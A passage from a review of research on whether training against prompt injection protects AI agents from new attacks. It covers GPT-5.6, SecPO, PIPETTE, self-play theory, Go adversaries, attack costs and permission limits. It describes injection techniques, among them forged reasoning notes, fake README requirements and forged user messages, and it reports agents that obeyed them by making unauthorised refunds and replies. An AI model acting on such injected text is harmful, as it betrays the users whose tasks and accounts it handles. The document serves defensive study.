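Outsiders will send an agent attacks that were not in its training or its tests. An attacker might reword the resignation email, improve it until it fools the agent more often, or use a different program to search for the wording. The same trick might appear in a picture, or in a customer database read by an agent with other tools. A developer might also want to reuse the training attacks on another model, and someone might invent a trick that no developer has trained against. The evidence that robustness carries over is good for rewordings and stronger attacks, and weakest for new tricks.

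### GPT-5.6 against stronger attacks and new tasks

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. Wallace and colleagues also excluded from training one dataset from each broad domain, such as web search and function calling, and all of agentic coding, where an agent works with files, repositories and other developer tools. The model's average resistance on these held-out sets rose above 50% and reached 89% at best.

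OpenAI's other tests of the same model gave very different figures:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger attacks, held-out datasets, agentic coding | OpenAI's automated attackers, stored | Over 50% resisted, 89% at best |
| Replica of the 2025 competition | GPT-Red, searching live | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Direct injections | GPT-Red, searching live | 0.05% of attempts succeeded |
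| Fake chain-of-thought collection | An attacker specialised in this class, stored | 95.9% resisted |
| Attacks recorded in the 2025 competition | People, stored | All resisted |

Much of the difference comes from how OpenAI chose the attacks. The stronger half contains only attacks that have succeeded before, whereas the live tests average over every attempt GPT-Red made, including the bad ones. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts on an old model and 200 succeed. The developer keeps the strongest 100 as a test, and the new model resists 70 of them. If the other 900 attempts all fail against the new model, its failure rate is 30% on the test but 3% over all the attempts.

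Some failures on the held-out sets may not be hijackings. Wallace and colleagues plot the defender's success rate on these sets, and in training a defender succeeds only if it both resists the injection and completes the user's task. If the plot uses the same definition, an agent that ignored the injection but got the task wrong counts as a failure. Wallace and colleagues also warn that ambiguous tasks and grading errors sometimes keep any model from reaching 100%.

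Direct injections are probably also easier to resist, because the rule and the attack arrive in separate messages, whereas an agent reading a web page has to distinguish the injection from information it needs. Even among direct injections, results depend on which attacks are chosen. The fake chain-of-thought collection, from a specialised attacker, succeeded 4.1% of the time, about 80 times as often as GPT-Red's average live attempt.

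The perfect score on human attacks is the least informative result. People wrote those attacks in 2025 against the models of the time, and nobody adapted them to GPT-5.6's responses. When Gray Swan tested the model on attacks from its 2026 competitions, the estimated chance of success within 15 attempts at a scenario was 27.0%. If the attempts were independent, the average success rate per attempt was at least 2%.

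Most of these attacks also came from the attacker that OpenAI used in training, or from a closely related one. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so the model could have learned patterns specific to those attacks along with any more general defence. Five of the six direct-injection benchmarks consist of attacks from OpenAI's own automated attackers. The sixth, Tensor Trust, comes from an online game in which people tried to get a model to grant access without the password. GPT-5.6 did better than GPT-5.1 on all six, which is some evidence that the gain extends beyond attacks in GPT-Red's style.

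A model could also score well by refusing more tasks. In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI reports that it tested general abilities and over-refusal and found normal capabilities unaffected. The announcement gives no over-refusal figures, so readers can't compare this training with the other defences on that measure.

### Fake chain-of-thought attacks from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6

Adversarial training can greatly reduce a model's vulnerability to a class of attack that the developer knows about. One example is fake chain-of-thought attacks, which imitate the model's private working notes. Of those in OpenAI's collection, 94.8% succeeded against GPT-5.1. OpenAI then trained its next models on attacks from successive versions of its automated attacker, and the success rate against GPT-5.6 was 4.1%. The announcement gives rounder figures, from above 95% to below 10%.

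In one example from Wallace and colleagues, a user asked for a PDF agenda for a children's sports camp. A search result contained forged notes about a payment instruction with the attacker's bank account number. GPT-5.1 accepted the notes and put the account number in the agenda. GPT-5.6 identified the passage as a malicious injection and ignored it.

The comparison covers only the first and last models, so it doesn't show whether the weakness shrank gradually or mostly disappeared in one release. It also doesn't measure resistance to new kinds of attack. OpenAI's attackers had been producing forged notes for months before GPT-5.6 was finished, so the model had probably trained on this kind of attack. The test shows that what it learned carried over to other examples of the same kind.

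### A different search method

An agent might learn patterns specific to the program that wrote its training attacks. To test for this, Chen and colleagues trained their SecPO models on attacks from PAIR, which revises eight drafts in parallel, and tested them against PISmith, TAP and the genetic search. TAP grows a tree of rewrites and prunes low-scoring branches. The genetic search keeps five groups of up to 100 candidates, writes new ones from earlier examples, and copies each group's best candidate to the next group every ten generations.

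These three unseen methods succeeded on average 10.5% of the time against SecPO's version of Llama and 9.2% against its version of Qwen, compared with about 90% against Meta-SecAlign, the earlier defence trained on fixed templates. TAP and the genetic search were stronger than the training search as well as different from it, because they had up to 800 tries per task instead of 240.

However, the methods overlap. In PAIR, TAP and the genetic search, a language model rewrites readable text in response to a score. PISmith's attacker also writes text and learns from a score. An agent that had learned to resist the kind of text language models write when guided by a score would do well against all of them.

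Chen and colleagues also tried two attacks that need access to the model's weights, which ordinary outsiders don't have. One, GCG, uses the weights to build a string of tokens that usually looks like gibberish. It succeeded 15.4% of the time against a version of Llama trained with SecPO on fixed templates, and 5.8% of the time after training on PAIR's attacks, so the benefit extended to text very unlike the training attacks. The other attack imitates the markers that separate the parts of a prompt. Its success rate rose from 6.0% to 10.6%, so training on stronger attacks didn't help against it and may have made the model slightly more vulnerable.

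### From short written tasks to working agents

SecPO's training examples are short written tasks, with no tools or sequences of actions. A model could learn to ignore an extra request in a short passage and still obey one that appears halfway through a long task.

The robustness that SecPO taught Qwen through short written tasks carried over to agents. On AgentDojo, the genetic search hijacked the SecPO version of Qwen on 8.8% of 80 attacked tasks, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign, which had also learned from short written tasks. The 95% confidence interval for SecPO runs from 3.6% to 17.2%, so the small sample can't explain the gap. Successful attacks on the SecPO model took 227 tries and cost $34.90 on average, compared with 109 tries and $5.92 for Meta-SecAlign, though the SecPO averages come from only seven successes.

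DTaP's attacks are fixed, but they cover a wider range of settings and arrive through several channels, and some create new records or replace whole documents. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against three versions of Qwen3.6-27B:

| DTaP cases | Original model | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,838 | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| 481 with an injection close to the user's task | 58.8% | 55.1% | 12.3% |
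| 123 with several injections | 51.2% | 33.3% | 3.3% |

In one case, a user asked a customer-service agent to refund a single damaged item, while several injections in the tools and records called for bulk refunds. The Meta-SecAlign agent refunded ten of other customers' orders. The SecPO agent refunded only the damaged item, even though none of its training examples had contained more than one injection.

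Resistance to one set of fixed attacks may not carry over even to another fixed set. Meta-SecAlign cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack by more than 90%, but on DTaP it did barely better than the undefended model.

### PIPETTE under adaptive attack

PIPETTE's agents did train on multi-step tasks with tools, all from AgentDyn. He and colleagues then ran TAP and the genetic search against them on 40 AgentDojo task pairs, with about 250 attempts per pair. The figures are the share of pairs on which at least one attempt succeeded:

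| Model | Defence | TAP | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-8B | PIPETTE | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Instruction hierarchy only | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

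PIPETTE had the lowest attack success rate in every comparison. On Llama-8B, TAP broke one fewer pair than it did against Meta-SecAlign and the genetic search broke four fewer, which is weak evidence of an improvement. The gains on the two larger models were much bigger. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI had trained to follow the instruction hierarchy, the genetic search broke 4 pairs, down from 37.

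These rates estimate neither the average risk nor the worst case. He and colleagues chose pairs on which fixed attacks had already hijacked an undefended Qwen3-4B, so the tasks were unusually vulnerable. But a language model with only 4 billion parameters wrote the attacks, and it wasn't told how PIPETTE works. Chen and colleagues used Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro for their genetic search on AgentDojo, with up to 800 tries. PIPETTE's 5.0% on Qwen therefore can't be compared directly with SecPO's 8.8%.

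The training and test tasks are also related. AgentDyn extends AgentDojo, and the two share tools for email, calendars, banking and files. Some of the attacker's goals are similar too, such as transferring money. Agent Security Bench is a separate collection whose tasks are less similar to the training tasks. On it, PIPETTE cut the average success rate of five fixed attacks from 21.35% to 0.55% on Qwen3.6-27B and from 22.30% to 1.75% on GPT-OSS-20B. The defence works beyond its training tasks, but the evidence on unrelated tasks comes only from attacks that don't adapt.

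### Instructions in pictures

An agent that uses screenshots or reads scanned documents can encounter an injection in an image. Chen and colleagues tested such injections with Repeat-After-Me, an attack that two of them had helped develop. It writes an instruction on top of a picture, then revises the instruction up to 1,600 times based on the model's responses. The attacker tried to get the model to reveal private information, make a malicious tool call in a simulation, or misuse tools in a working agent.

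| Attacker's goal | Original Qwen3.6-27B | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal private information | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Malicious tool call, simulated | 96% | 77% | 0% |
| Malicious action in a working agent | 80% | 92% | 0% |

SecPO was trained only on text. Its accuracy on ordinary questions about documents was only slightly lower than the original model's, at 95.2% compared with 96.0%, so it was still reading the pictures.

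This is the clearest case of robustness carrying over to an attack quite unlike the training data. Still, the attack consists of readable words, which Qwen can read in an image. The result suggests that the model treats a written instruction the same way however it arrives. It doesn't cover images that an attacker has altered pixel by pixel to steer the model without legible text, a method closer to the early attacks on image classifiers.

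### Another model

Training on attacks designed to beat one model can also protect another. Chen and colleagues found attacks by probing Llama, and training on them protected Qwen almost as well as Llama. The genetic search then succeeded on 13.3% of text tasks against Qwen and 12.3% against Llama.

The same stored attacks also improved SecOPD, which scores individual tokens. When SecOPD was trained on its original, weaker attacks, the attack success rate on DTaP was 48.4%, only slightly better than the undefended model's 52.4%. Training on the attacks found on Llama lowered the rate to 15.5%. The two sets of training examples differed only in their injections, so the stronger attacks must have caused the improvement.

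This may not work for every pair of models. Both results come from transferring attacks from Llama to the same Qwen model, and even with SecOPD, the genetic search still broke 34.4% of text tasks.

### A class missing from training

A developer can't test a class of attack that nobody has invented, but can imitate doing so by leaving a known class out of training and testing on it later. None of these three projects did this cleanly. Wallace and colleagues say their held-out attacks include entire classes, but they report dividing attacks by success rate and by task. The less successful attacks may well use the same strategies as the more successful ones, but execute them less well.

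He et al. come closer to testing an unseen attack with ChatInject, which imitates chat markers. It wasn't in their training data, and after PIPETTE's training it succeeded 0.48% of the time against Qwen3.6-27B, down from 33.10%, and 4.05% against GPT-OSS-20B, down from 46.43%. But PIPETTE's attacker had probably found related strategies by itself. For the two smaller models in the study, the strategies it had discovered scored about 0.60 and 0.77 for how fully they explained ChatInject's attacks, where 1 means completely. The training may therefore have already covered part of ChatInject's strategy in different wording.

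Fake chain-of-thought attacks were an unplanned test of how well robustness carries over to unseen attacks, and GPT-5.1's earlier robustness training gave almost no protection against strong examples. GPT-5.6 was trained on far harder and more varied attacks, so it may do better against the next new class. Its published results don't establish this, because a test can include only the classes its designers know. OpenAI reports in its announcement that further self-play kept uncovering new threats that broke existing models, and that training then reduced them.

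### A general rule or familiar patterns

Training may have taught these models a general rule that instructions in web pages and tool results have no authority. In that case, they should resist an injection in any wording or medium. If they instead learned what attacks usually look like, they should do well on attacks similar to those in their training and worse on less familiar ones.

SecPO's results on pictures and on several simultaneous injections suggest that the model learned the rule, since one that had only memorised suspicious phrases in short passages would be unlikely to succeed on either. Some of GPT-5.6's working notes also support this explanation. One published example includes the phrase "ignore injection in tool output, as untrusted", which refers to where the text came from. In other notes, the text is described as weird or malicious, which sounds more like recognising an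 attack. The notes are weak evidence for either explanation because they don't always reveal what caused a model's decision.

Meta-SecAlign's failures suggest that it learned to recognise attack patterns rather than to follow a general rule. Its training marked untrusted text with the same special label that SecPO uses, so the model could have learned to disregard any instruction under that label. It resisted the fixed templates but gave way when a search found other wording. GPT-OSS-20B had also been taught which sources take priority, yet the genetic search broke nearly every pair. Evidently, a model that knows the rule in easy cases may still fail to apply it in harder ones.

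The two explanations are compatible if the training attacks determine how much of the rule a model learns. A model can score well just by spotting the template if every attack follows one of a few templates. But when a search keeps changing the wording to get past the current model, the source of the text becomes a more reliable clue than its wording. This would explain why searched attacks help so much more than templates, and why He and colleagues found that training on a narrow collection can leave a model vulnerable to other strategies. This is a conjecture, because none of the three projects examined what the models had learned internally.

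Chen and colleagues reviewed 147 of the attacks that still work on SecPO and found that many presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, a user asked an agent to repair a programming environment, and the project's README file listed an unrelated piece of insecure code as a requirement for passing the tests. The agent made the repair but also wrote and ran the insecure code. The agent also finished the user's task in 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks. The model had encountered this strategy in training. In one published training example, the injection is presented as a compulsory final check on the user's task. The model seems to have learned to reject a competing task more reliably than an addition to the user's task.

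Even a perfectly learned rule depends on correct labels. If a user pastes a stranger's email into their own message, the email arrives with the user's authority, and SecPO's training doesn't prepare the model for that.

A developer could test the explanations directly by placing the same sentence in the user's message in one run and in a tool result in another. An agent that follows the rule should obey the sentence in the first run and ignore it in the second, whereas one that relies on suspicious wording would respond the same way in both. The test would be most useful with sentences from an attack class that the developer had deliberately left out of training.

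## What repeated training cannot guarantee against new attacks

An agent that resists one unfamiliar class of attack may still fall for the next. The strongest guarantee a developer could want would cover every attack, including those nobody has thought of yet:

$$L(\theta,t,a)=0\quad\text{for every task }t\text{ and every attack }a\in\mathcal{A}(t).$$

The loss is zero when the agent completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker. For repeated training to reach zero loss, the developer's attacker would have to find the worst attack on every task. Someone would also have to define the set of attacks $\mathcal{A}(t)$, or the developer couldn't tell whether the search had covered it. And the agent would have to resist every attack in that set after its last update.

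Repeated training does not guarantee that today's agents will resist new attacks. An attacker that stops finding new attacks may have missed some, because attackers rewarded only for success tend to repeat one strategy, as He et al. found. Possible attacks include any email a stranger could write, so training cannot cover them all. Trained agents also still fail against some attacks of the kinds they trained on, and later training can make them worse at resisting old ones.

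### Proofs for images and the trouble with text

Image classifiers can sometimes have a guarantee of this type, which researchers call certified robustness. Suppose a very simple classifier multiplies each pixel's value by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total $s$ is above zero. If an attacker may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$, the total can fall by at most $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, so the answer can't change as long as

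$$s>\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

Suppose the total is 5, the sizes of the weights add up to 300, and each pixel can change by at most 0.01. The total can then fall by no more than 3, so the image is still classified as a cat. This one calculation covers infinitely many altered images without testing any of them. For a network with many layers, the calculation has to include the range of possible values at each layer, which makes the bound looser and harder to compute.

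Adversarial training doesn't by itself prove that a model will resist new attacks. Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% accuracy on photographs altered by the strongest attack they had run, and a better attack could have lowered the figure.

The proof works because the attacker starts from a known image and may change it only slightly, which leaves the correct answer the same. Someone who sends a malicious email writes all of it, so there is no original to compare it with. Small changes to a text can also change what the agent should do. Adding "not" to a manager's approval reverses it, while a complete rewrite may keep its meaning. A developer might prove that an agent resists the resignation email with any three words replaced, but an attacker could write a different email. Developers also cannot test every possible text, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{250}$ texts of 50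 tokens.

### A theorem about self-play

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that seems to avoid the need to list attacks. In its method, Self-RedTeam, one language model plays both attacker and defender. The method deals with harmful user requests rather than prompt injection, but the reasoning is relevant to both.

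In one self-play game, an attacker writes a prompt, a defender replies, and a judge scores the reply between −1 and 1. An unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe one scores zero or more. The defender wants a high score and the attacker a low one. The game is at a Nash equilibrium when neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. If self-play reaches such an equilibrium, the defender provably replies safely to every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker never sent.

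The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, at equilibrium, the defender would give an unsafe reply to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1, the lowest possible score. At equilibrium the attacker is already doing as well as it can, so the defender's score must be −1. But a defender that refused every request would score at least zero, so the defender could do better by changing its strategy, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

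The equilibrium is hard to reach because it requires that no better prompt exist among all possible prompts, and establishing this is the same problem as finding the worst attack. In a real training run, the developer can observe only that this attacker has stopped improving. Self-RedTeam's attacker rewrote requests from a collection of 26,000 over 300 training steps, so it explored only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect equilibrium may be hard to achieve in practice and use the theorem as a reason to train both sides together.

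The proof also assumes the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. With random replies, the equilibrium constrains only the average score. Suppose a helpful, safe reply scores 1, an unsafe reply scores −1, and the best possible reply to some prompts is a refusal that scores 0. The attacker sends only those prompts. On a different prompt, the defender could give an unsafe reply half the time and a helpful, safe one otherwise, for an average of 0. The attacker would gain nothing by switching to that prompt, so this is still an equilibrium despite the unsafe replies.

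"Safe" in the theorem means safe according to the judge, so the guarantee doesn't cover replies that the judge misclassifies. The rewards in the experiments also differed from those in the proof. The attacker earned extra points for keeping the intent of the original request, with no matching loss for the defender, so the game was not strictly zero-sum. The defender lost points for refusing harmless requests, which made it more useful but made refusal a worse fallback than the proof assumes.

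Training helped a great deal, but the results were much weaker than the theorem's conclusion. Liu and colleagues started from a version of Llama-3.1-8B without its safety training. Their training cut the attack success rate from 99.1% to 24.0% on one set of adversarial requests and from 93.7% to 39.6% on a set of well-known jailbreaks. A variant without private reasoning cut the first rate to 6.2%, but it complied with only 47.0% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 99.2% for the starting model. In later experiments, self-play with single messages also gave some protection against attacks spread over several turns. The success rate of these attacks fell from 76% to 42% for the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only from 88% to 80% for Qwen2.5-7B.

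The theorem is harder to apply to agents, because an agent that refuses everything earns nothing under the reward $(1-G)\,U$. For agents, the proof would have to replace the defender that always refuses with one that completes every user's task under every attack. If such a defender were possible, an equilibrium would guarantee equally good behaviour, at least on average, but the developer is trying to find out whether one is possible.

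### Nine rounds of training in Go

The board game Go provides an earlier test of whether repeated training removes a weakness. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. The adversary lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by getting it to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the group. KataGo misjudged how much danger such groups were in. Human players can easily learn to defend against this cyclic attack.

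Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to remove the weakness through training. They expected Go to be a favourable case because the program already played far better than people, each turn allowed a limited number of moves, and they knew which attack to start with. In Go, defending against attacks also doesn't conflict with playing well, whereas an agent can become so cautious that it stops doing its job.

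They alternated between training the defender and training the adversary for nine rounds. In each round, the defender first played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its general skill. When its win rate levelled off, they trained the adversary against the new defender until the adversary won most games or reached a compute limit.

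Each defender learned to beat the adversary it had trained against, and the final defender could also beat all the earlier adversaries. A developer who tested it only against those adversaries would have concluded that the training had worked. But the adversary from the final round, which trained for longer than the earlier ones, still won 42% of games against the final defender, even when the defender searched 65,536 positions before each move.

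The researchers also trained a new adversary that had never played against any of the intermediate defenders. They started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. The new adversary found a different form of the cyclic attack and won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, well above the 64 that KataGo needs to play at a superhuman level. Training it took less than 5% of the compute used to train the defender.

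| Defender | Attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| After nine rounds | Final adversary from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh adversary, new cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh adversary, new cyclic attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New attack using a different weakness | 512 | 91% |
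| KataGo, May 2024 | New cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |

The last two rows cover versions that KataGo's developer had trained on examples of cyclic positions. The fourth row shows that the nine rounds helped. When the defender searched more deeply, the fresh adversary nearly always lost, whereas the original adversary had kept winning at that depth.

The most relevant finding for language agents is that a defender can beat every stored opponent and still lose to a newly trained one. It can also lose to a slight variation of an attack it has seen many times. People found the different cyclic attacks about equally easy to handle, but the program had evidently not learned what they had in common.

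The Go win rates don't carry over to language agents. The Go adversaries could query a copy of the defender's network at will, whereas someone attacking a hosted agent may be noticed. A language agent can also learn a rule about who has authority to give instructions, and KataGo had no comparable rule to learn. Chen and colleagues found that their SecPO models, trained against one search method, resisted three unseen methods about nine times in ten, a much better result than in Go. But their tests may have been easier. Only one of their attackers was trained afresh for each model, and it practised on 100 examples. The fresh Go adversary needed about 500 days of processor time to start winning most games against a defender that searched 256 positions.

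Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and suggested that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. The bottleneck was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. Language models can write attacks much faster, which may make such a collection more practical for agents. But there would still be no clear point at which a collection of attack emails was complete.

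### What still works against SecPO

Chen and colleagues found attacks that still succeed against SecPO. Many of these disguise an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task, as the README file did. The agent often finishes that task too, so the user gets the expected result and has little reason to check what else the agent did.

These attacks are hard to train against because some steps in a README file really are necessary. An agent that ignored all of them would often fail to repair the programming environment. To tell a real requirement from a false one, the agent might have to run the tests without the suspicious code or ask the user.

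Chen and colleagues expect some future attacks to contain no instructions. An attacker might file a false bug report that leads a coding agent to conclude that it needs a particular software package, which the attacker controls. An agent trained to ignore instructions in outside material could still be fooled, because the report contains none. The agent would be drawing a sensible conclusion from a false statement, as a human programmer might.

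### When the true and the false message look the same

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) make a general argument from this difficulty in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. They describe an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of the department has approved it. The agent can easily see that the email makes a request, but it needs to know whether the department head really approved the refund. If it disregards all such statements, it will reject genuine approvals, but if it accepts them, anyone can deceive it by inventing an approval.

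Their proof compares two situations in which the agent observes exactly the same things, including its history and the results of any checks. In one the approval is genuine, and in the other an attacker has made it up. Because the agent can't tell the situations apart, it must pay the refund with the same probability $p$ in both. It wrongly pays the forged claim with probability $p$ and wrongly blocks the genuine one with probability $1-p$, and so

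$$p+(1-p)=1,\qquad \max\{p,\,1-p\}\ge\tfrac12.$$

At least one of the two errors therefore has a probability of a half or more. More training can change $p$, but it can't give the agent the missing fact. This also answers the question the self-play theorem left open. Where two such situations exist, no agent can complete every user's task under every attack, even at equilibrium.

The result also applies to a human assistant who has the same email and no way to check it. It doesn't imply that half of all decisions will be wrong. If 10 out of 1,000 such emails are forged, an agent that always pays makes 10 mistakes and one that never pays makes 990. Which policy is better depends on how much harm comes from paying a forged claim and from delaying a genuine one.

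Real assistants were also deceived this way in tests. A user asked an email assistant only to summarise messages, and an attacker model tried to make it send a reply. The attacker had three independent runs on each of 150 scenarios, with up to 15 versions of the email per run. It succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.67% for emails that had not gone through this process. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user, which the assistant accepted as the user's permission. Without further changes, the best emails succeeded 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

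Earlier training against prompt injection doesn't necessarily protect agents from emails that falsely claim permission. When the user asked only for a summary, Llama-3.3-70B sent an unauthorised reply to 54.0% of such emails, and a version trained with Meta-SecAlign did so for 88.2%. The trained version also replied more often than the original when emails made no such claim, so greater susceptibility to false claims of authority doesn't fully explain the increase. Meta-SecAlign used fixed templates, and training on stronger attacks might produce a better result.

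The best reply to the argument is that an agent can often obtain more information. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem applies only if the agent cannot tell two situations apart, and they note that a trusted check can remove the ambiguity. The agent could verify a digital signature, look up the approval in the company's records or ask the user. For the forged message, it might only need to check the user's sent mail. The assistant in the experiment had no tool for this, and its standing instructions were not to ask before sending a reply it considered appropriate.

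Clearer instructions can also help. In another test, an email thread contained one request the user had authorised and one the user had not. GPT-5.4 carried out the unauthorised request in 34% of cases, but in none when the user stated that messages to outsiders needed approval. The same instruction reduced GPT-5.2's rate from 65% to 12%.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian answer that each check covers only some of the claims an attacker could invent. That is a good reason to doubt that a fully autonomous agent could ever avoid both kinds of error, but a weaker reason to think that agents must keep falling for serious attacks. A developer can require proof before an agent transfers money and accept more risk when it confirms a meeting. The agent would then delay some refunds and ask the user more questions.

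### Making attacks expensive

Even without a guarantee, training can be worthwhile if it makes attacks cost more than they are worth. In Chen and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, a successful genetic search against SecPO cost about six times as much on average as one against Meta-SecAlign.

These averages leave out the money spent on searches that failed. Suppose that every failed search used all 800 attempts, at the same average price per attempt as the successful ones. The last column below divides the estimated total cost by the number of successes:

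| Target | ASR@800 | Mean cost of a success | Median cost of a success | Estimated spending per success, including failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, original | 81.3% | $0.88 | $0.43 | $7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Meta-SecAlign | 78.8% | $5.92 | $2.56 | $18 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecPO | 8.8% | $34.90 | $13.20 | $1,300 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.3% | $8.64 | $1.44 | $340 |

When failed attempts are included, a successful attack costs about 70 times as much against SecPO as against Meta-SecAlign, up from six times when they are left out. The estimate is rough because SecPO's figures are based on only seven successful attacks, and an attacker could avoid the tasks that look hardest.

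The dollar amounts depend on the model that writes the attacks. Chen and colleagues have since released a version of the search that uses cheaper models and costs less than $200 for all 80 tasks, even if every search runs to the end. If this version worked equally well against SecPO, a success would cost under $30. Such prices can fall quickly, so the ratio between the prices for two defences is more useful to a developer than either price alone.

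Whether a cost of $30 or $1,300 deters a criminal depends on how much the attack would bring in. It would deter attacks on most people's calendars but not on a company's bank account. An attack that works on many users also costs less per user, although the genetic search tailors each attack to a single task.

Developers may be able to keep an advantage over attackers. Chen and colleagues report that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refuse to help write prompt injections, while several open-weight models still agree. They hypothesise that if the strongest models keep refusing outsiders but help authorised defenders, the defenders can train on better attacks than criminals can easily produce. This advantage would shrink as open models improve, or if outsiders learned to get around the refusals.

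OpenAI doesn't expect prompt injection ever to be fully solved. It said in its post on Atlas that the nature of the problem makes deterministic guarantees difficult. Its long-term aim is for people to trust an agent as they would a very capable colleague who understands security. Even careful colleagues sometimes believe a forged email, so meeting that high standard would not guarantee that an agent resists every attack.

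### What limits on permissions can guarantee

A developer can get a real guarantee by restricting what the agent is able to do, whatever it reads. Let $\mathcal{P}(t)$ be the set of action sequences that the surrounding software permits in task $t$, and let $H$ measure the harm that a sequence does. If the software fixes this set before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written, and enforces it correctly, then

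$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}(t)} H(\theta,t,a)\;\le\;\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}(t)} H(p).$$

The right side contains neither the attacks nor the model's weights, so the developer doesn't have to list what attackers might write or prove anything about the neural network. An agent without access to the user's email account can't send a resignation letter from it, however persuasive the instructions are. OpenAI accordingly recommended that Atlas users keep the agent logged out when a task didn't require their accounts, or log in only to the sites it needed.

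CaMeL is a more flexible system of this kind. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that it divides the work between two language models. A privileged model receives the user's trusted request and writes a short Python program that sets out which tools to call and in what order. A quarantined model extracts information from emails and web pages, but it can't call tools or change the program. In the resignation example, the program would read the relevant dates and draft an out-of-office reply. The malicious email could put false text into a field, but it couldn't add a step that writes to the chief executive.

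A fixed program isn't enough to stop an attacker who can change the information it uses. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how CaMeL's software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the data against security policies before every tool call. If a malicious document supplies a new recipient for a confidential file, the software can block the transfer even though sending a file was part of the plan.

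This protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the loss of utility comparatively modest and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. But the loss should be greater on tasks where the agent learns what to do next only from what it reads. For example, a program can include a branch for shoes rated below 4.0 because the user mentioned that condition, but it may have no branch for a website that unexpectedly asks for a verification code. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian similarly object that a system that cuts the agent off from outside claims also prevents it from acting on a genuine approval.

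The guarantee also depends on the quality of the policies and of the software that enforces them. Sandboxes are programs meant to limit what other software can do, and Chen and colleagues point to several failures in 2026 of sandboxes that people had believed secure. Even with perfect software, an attacker can exploit an action that the policy permits. If a user asks an agent to pay the month's bills, the plan has to include payments, and a forged invoice can supply the payee and the amount. A policy could restrict payments to companies the user has paid before, but the agent would still have to recognise a false bill in the name of one of those companies, and training could help with that.
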